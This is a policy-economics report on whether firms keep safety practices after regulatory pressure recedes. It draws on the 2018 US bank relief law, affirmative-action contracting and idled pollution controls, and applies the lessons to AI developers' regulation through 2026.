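# Do corporate safety investments survive when regulatory pressure recedes?

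## What counts as a safety investment, and how regulatory pressure rises and falls

A safety investment is any money, staff, computing power, procedure, or binding promise that a firm devotes to preventing harm. For example, a bank might hire people to estimate how much it could lose on its loans, and an AI developer might set aside computing power to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. Little of this spending brings in revenue, and firms do much of it because regulators press them to.

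Regulatory pressure means the legal duties, supervision, enforcement and credible threat of new rules that a firm faces at a given time. This pressure rises and falls, and a period in which it falls across an industry is a deregulatory swing. Every swing raises the question of which of the teams, controls and commitments built under pressure firms will keep once they are free to drop them.

One way to measure whether safety investments survive is the retention rate of a practice, which is the share of firms that still follow it a stated time after the pressure for it eased. A tally of committees and posts can overstate this rate, because a firm can keep a committee that no longer decides anything, or keep a post but let the people under it leave.

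Most of the usable evidence comes from US banks. Congress and the bank regulators have tightened and loosened their rules several times since 1980, often with a cutoff at an exact dollar size, so researchers can compare banks that got relief with slightly larger ones that did not. AI developers are few and young, and no comparable cutoff separates them.

### Risk functions, stress tests and supervision

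A bank's risk function consists of the staff who measure and limit its risks independently of those who earn its revenue. The chief risk officer (CRO) heads it. The board risk committee, a group of directors above the CRO, oversees the firm's risk management. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) sets rules for both roles at larger banks. The committee must have a written charter, deal only with risk, report directly to the full board and meet at least once a quarter. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm, and the chair may not have worked for the bank in the previous three years. The CRO oversees the firm's risk limits and the testing of its controls, and reports to both the committee and the chief executive. The bank must also set the CRO's pay so that it does not discourage an objective view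 of the risks. An outsider can easily check some of these terms, such as the quarterly meeting, but would find it harder to check whether the chief executive listens to the CRO.

A stress test calculates a bank's losses and capital under an assumed severe downturn. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* explains that ordinary capital requirements are instead based on what a bank's assets are worth now. The 2017 stress test scenario combined a severe global recession with trouble in the markets for corporate loans and commercial property. Banks run some tests themselves, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and a main bank regulator, runs others using the banks' data.

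Supervision is continuing inspection by officials, as distinct from the written rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, describes it as a diagnostic tool that depends on judgement, because examiners decide how broad an examination is and which risks to prioritise. When they find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which requires the bank to fix it. They also grade banks, and a poor grade for management can hold back a bank's expansion. Because examiners' findings are mostly confidential, a fall in supervision is harder for outsiders to detect and date than a change in the law, which is public.

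### Four ways in which pressure recedes

A legislature or agency can repeal a rule, which ends the duty on a known date for every firm subject to it. Firms that keep their safety investments after that date do so by choice or because another rule still requires them.

A government can also keep a rule but raise the size at which it begins to apply. The rule still covers the largest firms but no longer covers smaller ones, though a bank that is growing quickly has to expect to become subject to it again. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 (the "2018 relief law") worked mainly this way.

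Regulators can cut inspection and enforcement without changing the rules. A bank then has the same legal duties, but fewer examiners visit, and those who do raise fewer problems. The Federal Reserve has moved in this direction since 2025.

Regulatory pressure can also fall when an expected rule never takes effect. US regulators proposed in 2023 to raise capital requirements for large banks by an estimated 16 percent, and a 2024 revision lowered the figure to 9 percent for the very largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither version took effect. When the plan stalled, a bank that had begun to prepare had the same legal duties as before, but one less reason to keep preparing.

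Banks have faced all four, while AI developers have mostly faced the last, which limits how far the banking evidence applies to them. A bank that drops a committee after repeal has had years of practice with a binding duty, along with the staff, budgets and examiners' letters that came with it, whereas an AI developer that drops a team after a bill fails may never have had any of these.

### US bank rules from 1980 to the 2018 relief law

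Congress loosened banking rules in the early 1980s. A 1980 law began to phase out ceilings on the interest that banks could pay depositors, and the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 let savings and loan associations, which had mostly made home mortgages, lend far more widely. Hundreds of them failed over the following decade. Congress tightened the rules in 1991 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which required regulators to inspect most banks every year and take progressively harsher steps as a bank's capital shrank. Congress wanted to give officials less room to delay in the hope that a bank would recover.

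Regulation loosened again between 1999 and 2004. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 repealed the Depression-era provisions that kept commercial banks and securities firms under separate ownership. A 2000 law left most privately negotiated derivatives unregulated, and in 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate their capital. In 2002, however, Congress responded to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and managers to report on the controls behind them. A listed bank in 2003 therefore faced more pressure over its bookkeeping even as regulators were relaxing limits on its risk-taking.

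Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The act required the Fed to apply "enhanced prudential standards" to every bank holding company (the parent company that owns a bank) with $50 billion or more in assets. These included stress tests, liquidity requirements, limits on exposure to any single counterparty, and "living wills", which are plans for winding the firm down safely. The $50 billion threshold was disputed almost immediately. The Congressional Research Service looked for a natural gap in size between banks that threatened the whole system and banks that did not, and found none, because each bank was only a little larger than the next.

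The 2018 law reduced the number of banks subject to Dodd-Frank's stricter rules. According to the Richmond Fed's *Debating the 2018 Banking Regulatory Bill*, its sponsors thought Dodd-Frank treated small lenders like Wall Street giants and was driving them out of business. Opponents accepted some relief for community banks but objected to the rest. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that the bill would deregulate all but 13 of the country's largest banks. The bill passed 67 to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House, with real support from both parties, which may have made the relief look durable to the banks that received it.

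### What the 2018 law lifted, and at what size

*Financial Services Regulatory Reform Legislation* (2018), a memorandum by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, goes through the changes duty by duty. Holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets became exempt from the enhanced standards on the day of signing, May 24, 2018. Those with between $100 billion and $250 billion were due to become exempt 18 months later. But Congress let the Fed reimpose any standard on any company in this middle group if it judged the standard appropriate for financial stability or the company's own soundness, and required it to keep stress-testing the group "periodically". Companies with $250 billion or more stayed under the standards, as did global systemically important banks of any size.

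The threshold for stress tests that a bank runs itself rose from $10 billion to $250 billion, and the threshold for the board risk committee at publicly traded companies rose from $10 billion to $50 billion.

The Congressional Research Service listed 38 institutions that were above the old threshold in June 2017. Five had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, 21 had between $100 billion and $250 billion, and 12 had more. One of the 21, State Street, stayed fully covered because of its global importance. The treatment of the other 20 depended on how the Fed used its discretion.

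The Federal Reserve used much of its discretion. Its final rule (Federal Reserve, 2019), which took effect on December 31, 2019, sorted companies with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. Companies in the lowest category, which had less than $250 billion and no other risk markers, still faced a Fed-run stress test every two years and a lighter version of the liquidity rules. A company of the same size moves into a stricter category if it has $75 billion or more in cross-border activity, short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure. So although the statute raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, some of the rules still applied to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. For a company without those risk markers, the main thresholds changed as follows.

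| Duty | Began at, before May 2018 | Begins at, after the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | $10 billion if publicly traded, otherwise $50 billion | $50 billion, publicly traded or not |
| Chief risk officer | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Stress test run by the bank | more than $10 billion | $250 billion |
| Stress test run by the Fed | $50 billion, every year | $100 billion, every second year; $250 billion, every year |
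| Liquidity stress tests and buffer | $50 billion | $100 billion, lighter below $250 billion |

A bank holding company with $60 billion in assets still needs a CRO, though the statute no longer requires it. Sullivan & Cromwell list the CRO among the enhanced standards, and the law exempted companies under $100 billion from all of those standards except the risk committee. The Federal Reserve kept the requirement for both a risk committee and a CRO at holding companies with $50 billion or more, because it considered independent risk management appropriate at that size. It also extended the requirement to large savings and loan holding companies, which had not been subject to it before.

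Researchers can make the opposite mistake with smaller banks, which had no CRO duty to lose in 2018. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) already started that duty at $50 billion in assets, a year before the relief law. The law freed a bank with $20 billion from running its own stress tests and, if its shares traded publicly, from having a risk committee. Comparing the number of CROs at such banks before and after 2018 may still reveal something about fashion or examiners' preferences, but it cannot measure how firms respond to the repeal of a CRO rule.

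Banks below $50 billion still faced some regulatory pressure. In its 2019 rule, the Federal Reserve said it would review their risk management through ordinary supervision and expected every firm to have processes in proportion to its risks. A $20 billion bank that kept its risk committee in 2020 was no longer required to have one, but examiners might still ask about it. The law did not itself amend the Fed's regulations, so a researcher comparing banks before and after the relief can reasonably date it to either May 2018 or December 2019.

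### The 2023 failures and the easing of 2025 and 2026

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in the spring of 2023. Critics of the 2018 law felt vindicated, while its supporters, the Richmond Fed reports, blamed the banks' managers and the supervisors. Tighter rules looked likely for a while, and that year's capital proposal dates from this period, but the direction of policy then changed.

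This time supervision changed before most of the written rules did. In October 2025 Bowman told staff that the Fed's supervision and regulation division would shrink from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Banking Dive noted that this was a cut of roughly 30 percent, against 10 percent for the Fed as a whole. In the same week, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) gave examiners new instructions. The Federal Reserve (2025) published them that November, explaining that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the text the following April, partly to clear up questions from the staff.

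Bowman (2026) made the case for these changes in *Supervision and regulation*, her testimony to Congress in June. Fed staff had reviewed every outstanding matter requiring attention and found that many concerned procedures or documentation, or held ordinary banks to the practices of the most complex ones. In her view, such findings distracted banks and examiners from the risks that cause banks to fail. Michael Barr, her predecessor as vice chair and still a Fed governor, had already defended the older approach in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025). Reg Report's *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Fed needed nearly a decade after the financial crisis to build a capacity it was now dismantling almost overnight. He added, according to MNI's *Fed's Oversight Cuts Present Risks To America-Barr*, that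 weak supervision has often come before financial excess and instability. Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a financial boom*, extended the criticism to changes to the rules themselves.

It is not yet clear which of them is right about the next crisis, but they agree that examiners are asking less about procedures and documentation. These are a large part of what a risk function produces, so the easing is directly relevant to the kind of safety investment discussed here, whatever its effect on the soundness of banks.

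Official grades will not show whether banks have let these things slip. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Fed judged about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets to be well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. The Fed revised its rating system in between, so the rise could reflect better management, an easier test, or both.

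Several of the changes to written rules were still unfinished in December 2026. Regulators had completed a simpler capital test for community banks in April, but the broader capital proposals of March 2026 were awaiting final adoption. *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed in June to trim large banks' living wills and lower its insurance charges. Size thresholds are also due to change again. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) described a plan in October to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. EconoTimes reports that the Fed is also working on a way to adjust its fixed dollar cutoffs every five years, so relief like that of 2018 would recur regularly.

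### AI developers from 2023 to December 2026

No federal statute has put duties like Dodd-Frank's on AI developers. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and publish the models' known limits. An executive order that October required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the proposed regulation never took effect. The revocation repealed an existing duty, but a light one, since the order had required developers to provide information and had not stopped them from releasing anything. An expected rule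 had also failed in California in September 2024, when the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and exposed their developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

Federal politicians next tried to restrain the states. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December the president signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

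States passed laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

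These laws specify much less than bank rules, which require a bank with $60 billion in assets to employ a chief risk officer. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but the developer writes that framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law allows a framework to include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or deploying a model if the developer cannot reduce its risks enough. It also allows a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without it.

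In Europe, regulatory pressure rose later and came with stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). Europe has also relaxed some requirements, with an amendment that postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Those duties fall mainly on particular applications, and the Commission's new powers over the makers of the largest models still took effect on schedule.

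Even in Washington, regulatory pressure has not only fallen. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. The FTC needed no new AI law to do this, and a company that hasn't done what it told the public about its safeguards has reason to worry.

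Federal pressure on AI developers fell in January 2025 and stayed low until the subpoenas, while state and European pressure rose through 2026, so developers have not been through a simple deregulation. The industry came closest to one in 2025, after the executive order was revoked and before SB 53 applied. Even then, the EU's first duties for general-purpose models began in August, a year before regulators could enforce them. A developer that cut a safety team in those months faced lighter rules but could already see heavier ones coming.

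## Why a firm keeps or cuts a safety practice once the pressure eases

When a rule lapses, or examiners stop asking about it, someone in the firm has to decide whether the practice behind it is still worth paying for. An inequality can describe that decision for a single year. The firm keeps the practice if

B + pF + qR > C

Running the practice for the year costs the firm C. The practice's private benefit, B, is what it would be worth to the firm if nobody required it. A good risk team, for example, prevents bad loans. If the firm lacks the practice, it has a chance p of paying a penalty F. There is also a chance q that the rule returns, and a firm that dropped the practice would then have to spend R to rebuild it.

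Suppose a practice costs $10 million a year to run and brings the firm a private benefit of $6 million, and the penalty for lacking it is $60 million. With these invented figures, the firm's decision to keep or cut the practice can change twice even though the practice stays the same.

| Situation (all amounts in $ million) | B | pF | qR | Total | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a penalty | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 10 | Keep |
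| 2% chance of a penalty | 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 10 | Cut |
| 2% chance of a penalty, 30% chance that the rule returns, $15 million to rebuild | 6 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 10 | Keep |

The private benefit alone falls $4 million short of the running cost. If the rule has no chance of returning, the threat of a penalty makes up the difference only while the probability of a penalty is above about 6.7 percent. Below that, the firm drops the practice even though it still runs some risk of punishment, so a safety investment can end even if regulators repeal nothing.

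The last row is based on a 30 percent chance that the rule returns within the year. If that 30 percent is instead spread evenly over five years, the chance in any one year is about 7 percent, the expected rebuilding cost falls to about $1 million, and the firm cuts the practice.

### Money already spent and money the firm would have to spend again

The inequality omits the cost of setting up the practice because the firm cannot recover it by stopping. A bank that switches off its loan-monitoring system, for example, saves only what the system costs to run. Practices that are cheap to run therefore tend to survive even if they were expensive to build, while a team of analysts is more likely to be cut because it has to be paid every month.

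The set-up cost matters again if the firm might have to pay it a second time. Dixit (1989) found in a model that even small irrecoverable costs can make firms noticeably slower to leave a market. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms often run at an operating loss for long periods, and explained this by comparing investments to financial options. Closing is hard to reverse, so a firm unsure about the future has reason to bear a loss for a while and see what happens. The firm in the last row of the table faces this choice. It loses $2.8 million by keeping the practice for a year, but avoids a 30 percent chance of a $15 million bill.

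Dixit also noted that firms wait until prices are well above their costs before they invest. Similarly, when a rule is only a possibility, a firm without a safety practice may put off building it, while a firm that already has the practice keeps it, even though both expect the same rule. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the banking evidence to AI developers.

### Courts, investors, foreign rules and rivals

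A regulator's fine is only one part of the penalty F. Customers or shareholders who suffer a loss can sue, and the firm may then have to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Even unlikely lawsuits can matter, because the sums are sometimes very large. Even if the rule had no prospect of returning, the firm in the example would keep the practice at a 2 percent chance of a penalty if the expected award were above $200 million. If a firm drops a safeguard, a plaintiff may also find a memo in which the firm's staff argued for keeping it, and use it as evidence.

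Investors and insurers can raise the private benefit of a safety practice. A lender may charge a bank less if it trusts the bank's risk controls, and an insurer may make a safeguard a condition of the policy. Neither has to change its terms when a legislature repeals a rule. But they can reward only what they can observe, and much of a risk function's work is invisible from outside.

A firm that cuts a safety practice after one government eases its pressure can still face penalties in other jurisdictions. The European Commission can still fine an American AI developer that sells its models in Europe, whatever happens in Washington. The developer may also find it cheaper to run one testing procedure for all markets than two. Foreign rules do less to preserve the practice when the firm can easily separate its markets, for example by releasing a product later in Europe than at home.

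Competition gives firms a reason to cut the practice. While a rule binds every firm in an industry, a safeguard that slows product releases slows them for everyone, and no firm loses customers by complying. After repeal, a firm that keeps the safeguard may lose sales to rivals that have dropped theirs. If those lost sales come to $5 million in the example, the full cost of the practice rises to $15 million, and the firm cuts it despite the 30 percent chance that the rule returns. Deregulation can therefore make a practice more expensive to keep as well as less risky to drop, and each rival that drops it raises the cost for the firms that still keep it.

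### Structures for show and specialists with a business case

In the inequality, the firm is a single decision-maker that either has a practice or does not. Organisational sociologists have questioned both assumptions.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many formal structures exist because society expects a respectable organisation to have them. A firm sets up a department or adopts a procedure to look rational and modern, and using standard techniques also helps it avoid claims of negligence. These structures can get in the way of daily work, so the organisation keeps them separate from that work and relies on confidence and good faith instead of closely inspecting what they achieve. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman made a similar argument about civil rights law in 1992. When a law is vague about what compliance requires, she argued, employers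 first create visible symbols of compliance, and these can come to define what compliance means.

If that is right, a firm can keep a practice in form only, instead of fully keeping or cutting it. Suppose the firm in the example could keep a committee's name and charter for $1 million a year, with no staff, and still get $2 million of goodwill from outsiders who cannot tell the difference. At a 2 percent chance of a penalty and no prospect of the rule returning, the full practice loses $2.8 million a year and the unstaffed committee gains $1 million, so the firm keeps the unstaffed committee.

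The other account gives more weight to the people firms hired because of the rules. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) traces the history of equal-opportunity offices in American companies. During the 1970s the federal government actively enforced discrimination law but left unclear what compliance required, so employers hired specialists to work it out. The Reagan administration cut enforcement in the early 1980s, and the programs survived. By then the specialists were a group inside the firm with an interest in keeping the programs. They also began to justify the programs on grounds of efficiency instead of legal compliance, and described their work as diversity management.

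The specialists persuaded their employers that B in the inequality was higher than anyone had thought. They may have been right. Formal job descriptions and performance reviews, which spread partly as protection against discrimination claims, became ordinary parts of personnel management and were useful for other purposes. But a department's staff are hardly neutral judges of its value, and a program can survive whether or not it works. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly examined whether diversity programs worked, using data on 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Making particular staff responsible for diversity did the most to increase it. Diversity training did the least to increase it but remained popular.

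The two accounts differ on what happens when a firm cuts its safety specialists. If a safety structure exists for show, the firm can let the specialists go and keep the structure in name. If practices last because specialists defend them, further cuts should follow, since the people who would have argued for the other practices are gone.

### Hiring after affirmative-action duties end

Federal contracting provides a good test because the same rules began and stopped applying to thousands of firms at different times. Executive Order 11246, issued by President Johnson in 1965, required federal contractors to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each workplace and update it annually. These requirements ended when a firm lost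 its contracts.

Miller (2017) followed workplaces through this process in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, using staffing reports that employers filed with the government between 1978 and 2004. His main sample contains 36,030 workplaces that came under the duty and later left it. He compared the Black share of employees at each workplace in the years around the change, using workplaces that never held a contract to account for regional trends.

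Before the first contract, the Black share was flat relative to those other workplaces. From about 14 percent, it rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the duty began and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the duty ended. Growth slowed when the duty ended, from about 0.32 points a year to 0.17, so the duty probably still had some effect until then. But the gains did not reverse, and Miller still found them more than a decade later.

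The prospect of another contract does not seem to explain this. A firm that expects to bid again might keep its hiring practices to avoid the cost of rebuilding them, which is the qR term in the inequality. If that were the reason, and firms had some idea of their own chances, the Black share should have grown faster at workplaces that later won another contract than at those that never did. Miller found that it grew at a similar pace in both groups. The Black share also kept rising while the chance of holding a contract in the following year dropped quickly, to about 25 percent after one year without a contract and about 8 percent after four.

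Miller's preferred explanation is a lasting rise in the private benefit. To comply, an employer might train recruiters, develop job tests or build links with schools and employment agencies. These investments help it better judge applicants it would previously have overlooked, and they remain useful after the contract ends. His evidence for this is indirect, because he could see who worked at each site but not how the site hired. Managers may also have changed their beliefs about Black workers, or new employees may have referred friends. Any of these would make the change last, but only better hiring methods would be comparable to a safety practice that a firm chose to keep.

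The size of the effect is also disputed. Kurtulus, using one of the same datasets, had found an increase of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within about four years of a firm becoming a contractor. Miller replies that this method compares current contractors with a group that includes former ones. If former contractors keep their gains, the comparison hides part of the effect. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the gains persist, which Kurtulus and Miller disagree about.

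Police departments provide some independent support. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Miller and Segal (2012) studied American law enforcement agencies that courts had ordered to hire more Black officers. Black employment rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. The gains did not erode in the fifteen years after the orders ended, although growth in these agencies stalled.

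For federal contractors, the pressure had never been very strong. Officials reviewed about 1 percent of covered workplaces in 2004, and they barred only 43 companies from federal work between the program's start and 2001. A firm that stopped being a contractor therefore reduced its expected penalty by less than the written rules might suggest. It could also still be sued under the general ban on employment discrimination.

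### Pollution controls left idle

Pollution controls at coal-fired power plants are almost the opposite case, because they are expensive to run and bring the owner hardly any benefit. Burning coal produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Selective catalytic reduction can remove more than 90 percent of them by injecting ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. Across the eastern states, the number of coal-fired units with this equipment grew from 6 in 1998 to 250 in 2014. A plant earns nothing from cleaner exhaust itself. Its reason to run the system was a federal trading program that required a permit for every ton it emitted.

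A permit price is an unusually clear measure of regulatory pressure. A plant that emits another ton must use up a permit, so the penalty is certain (p equals 1) and its size is the market price. McNevin (2015), in *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units*, examined what happened when that price collapsed. A permit to emit a ton of NOx in summer cost $6,650 in January 2009 and less than $100 by August 2011, and the price never recovered before the program ended in 2014. The legal duty to hold permits had not changed, but there were too many permits, because plants had carried over about 275,000 from an earlier program and the regulator made nearly 200,000 more available. The average price of sulfur dioxide permits also fell, from $534 a ton in 2007 to $2.12 in 2011, according to the federal energy statistics agency, EIA.

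Running the controls now cost far more than it saved. McNevin puts the price of ammonia at about $470 a ton in these years and assumes that a plant needs roughly a ton of it to remove a ton of nitrogen oxides, which overstates the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency's technical document *EGU NOX Mitigation Strategies Final Rule TSD* (2016) puts the figure at 0.57 tons, which would lower the ammonia bill to about $270, still more than the price of a permit. The agency also counted the catalyst, labour and electricity for the fans, and estimated that a plant with an idle system would pay up to about $1,400 for each ton it removed after restarting. The estimated cost was below that figure for 229 of the 255 units it assessed.

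These are running costs, since the equipment was still in place. A plant could turn idled controls back on without rebuilding them, so the possibility of permit prices recovering gave it little reason to keep them running in the meantime.

Many plants cut back. Among the region's 200 largest emitters, the units with catalytic controls doubled their emission rates during the program. By 2014 their rates averaged 3.3 times each unit's best. One unit's rate fell from 0.355 pounds per million British thermal units of fuel to 0.039 after it installed the controls, but was back up to 0.367 by 2014. McNevin estimates that plants released 290,000 tons of avoidable pollution over five summers.

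Besides low permit prices, these plants were strained by weak demand for electricity and by natural gas prices, which fell by 77 percent between June 2008 and April 2012. Linn and McCormack (2017), in *The Roles of Energy Markets and Environmental Regulation in Reducing Coal-Fired Plant*, attribute nearly all of the decline in coal plants' profits to gas prices and electricity consumption. Owners would have been looking for savings regardless of permit prices. Competition gave them a further reason to use less ammonia, because ammonia makes each unit of electricity more expensive and grid operators generally call on the cheapest plants first.

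But some plants kept their controls running under these conditions because their state operating permits required low emissions, whatever the price of a federal permit. In western states outside the trading program, where plants relied on such limits, average emission rates were consistently close to the best the equipment could achieve. States differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is good evidence that the lack of a penalty mattered and that a rule in one jurisdiction can preserve a practice after pressure from another has gone.

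Operators also rarely left the equipment completely unused. According to EPA's *EGU NOX Mitigation Strategies Final Rule TSD* (2023), most units with room for improvement were already running their controls to some extent. An operator can inject less ammonia or delay replacing a worn catalyst, and neither change would show up in an inventory of installed equipment. Linn and McCormack report that the power sector's emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by two-thirds between 2005 and 2015, so underusing the controls made the decline smaller but did not reverse it.

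### What the model predicts

Practices that are cheap to run, such as a written procedure or a job test, should mostly last, because a manager saves almost nothing by abolishing them. If many firms drop such practices soon after a rule ends, the inequality omits a factor, perhaps that managers resented the rule enough to spend money removing the practices it introduced.

Costly practices with little private benefit should shrink soon after the expected penalty falls. Where a firm can scale back a practice without ending it, the decline will probably appear in budgets and staff numbers before it appears in a list of departments. The model also implies that firms should be quicker to cut what they can easily restart. A firm can put an idle catalyst back into use when the rule returns, but it may struggle to replace specialists who have left. If it expects the rule to return, it should therefore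 keep its specialists longer than it keeps running a machine that costs as much, provided its managers realistically estimate how long it takes to rebuild a team.

The visible parts of a safety practice will probably last longer than the parts outsiders cannot easily see. A bank's board risk committee, for example, appears in documents that investors read, so the bank has a reason to keep it after it is no longer required. The committee's staffing and influence are likely to decline first because investors cannot easily see them.

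Practices that put a firm at a disadvantage against its rivals are likely to be among the first it cuts, even if it considers them worthwhile. A firm may also keep such a practice only as long as others do the same, as AI developers do with competitor clauses. The main exception is likely to be a safeguard that another government still requires of all the leading firms, because none of them loses customers by keeping it.

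## Risk committees, chief risk officers and stress tests after the 2018 relief

After the 2018 relief law, banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets no longer had to run their own stress tests or, if their shares traded publicly, keep a board risk committee. The model in the previous section predicts that most would keep the committee, which is cheap and visible to investors. It also predicts that banks would cut back more on stress testing, which costs more and can be reduced without being ended. Banks' behavior seems to fit both predictions, though most of the evidence comes from surveys of bankers. Interpreting a retention rate also requires knowing how many banks had the practice before any rule required it.

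### How risk committees spread before the law required them

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) counts board risk committees at US banks from 2003 to 2018. The table gives the share of banks that had one in selected years.

| Year | Banks above $10 billion | Banks below $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 19.8% | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 35.8% | 5.7% |
| 2008 | 42.0% | 8.5% |
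| 2010 | 60.6% | 22.7% |
| 2014 | 100% | 39.6% |
| 2017 | 100% | 44.0% |
| 2018 | 100% | 39.3% |

Dodd-Frank became law in July 2010, and banks had until 2015 to comply. Three in five large banks already had a risk committee by the end of 2010. The share had risen from 42.0 to 56.5 percent in 2009. Some boards may have acted because they expected the law, but the financial crisis could also have persuaded them.

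The team later repeated the count using only banks with fuller data, which cut the 2018 sample from 410 banks to 206. In the smaller sample, 20 percent of large banks had a risk committee in 2003, over 45 percent from 2007 and over 90 percent from 2014. Among small banks, the 2018 figure was 54.2 percent, compared with 39.3 percent in the larger sample, so the small-bank figure depends heavily on which banks the sample includes.

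The mandate never applied to small banks, but the number of small banks with a risk committee in the larger sample rose from about 17 in 2003 to about 136 in 2017. The total number of small banks in the sample fell by almost half over the same period, but the rise cannot just reflect the disappearance of banks without committees, because it is a rise in the number of banks with committees, not only in their share. Some adopters were probably growing towards $10 billion and preparing for the mandate, and examiners may have encouraged others.

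Stulz and colleagues argue that many boards simply found a risk committee useful. An audit committee can check figures from a bank's accounts, such as loan losses. A bank that trades derivatives also relies on estimates of what it could lose, which accounting rules don't cover, and someone on the board has to judge whether those estimates are sound. In 2006, before the crisis and the mandate, risk committees were more common at larger and more complex banks, and at banks with less capital to absorb losses.

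A second count puts early adoption by large banks even higher. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) identified 52 banks that were above $10 billion both when Dodd-Frank became law and in 2014. Of these, 38 already had a risk committee when it became law. If every bank that acted only because of the law had later dropped its committee, nearly three quarters of the group would still have had one. The share was probably lower among banks of $10 billion to $50 billion, because the biggest banks tended to adopt first. Even so, the right baseline for a retention rate after 2018 is somewhere around half or more, not zero.

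### What banks reported keeping

In January 2019, Bank Director, a trade publisher for bank boards, surveyed 180 directors and executives at banks with $250 million to $50 billion in assets. In the resulting report, *Banks Regain Sovereignty Over Risk Practices* (2019), 93 percent of respondents at banks above $10 billion said their board still had a separate risk committee. At banks between $1 billion and $10 billion, which had never been required to have one, 59 percent said their board had one.

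The 93 percent is close to the share of large banks that had a committee while the mandate applied, so there may have been no decline. But the survey took place only eight months after the law passed, and the Federal Reserve did not amend its regulation until the end of 2019. Boards had had little time to reorganise, and a cautious bank's lawyers might have advised it to wait.

The respondents also chose to take part, and people who answer a survey about risk probably take the subject more seriously than those who ignore it. Perhaps few of the respondents worked at banks of the relevant size. In Bank Director's *2026 Risk Survey* (2026), only 8 percent of respondents came from banks above $10 billion. If the share was similar in 2019, about 14 respondents came from such banks, and one answer would move the result for that group by seven percentage points.

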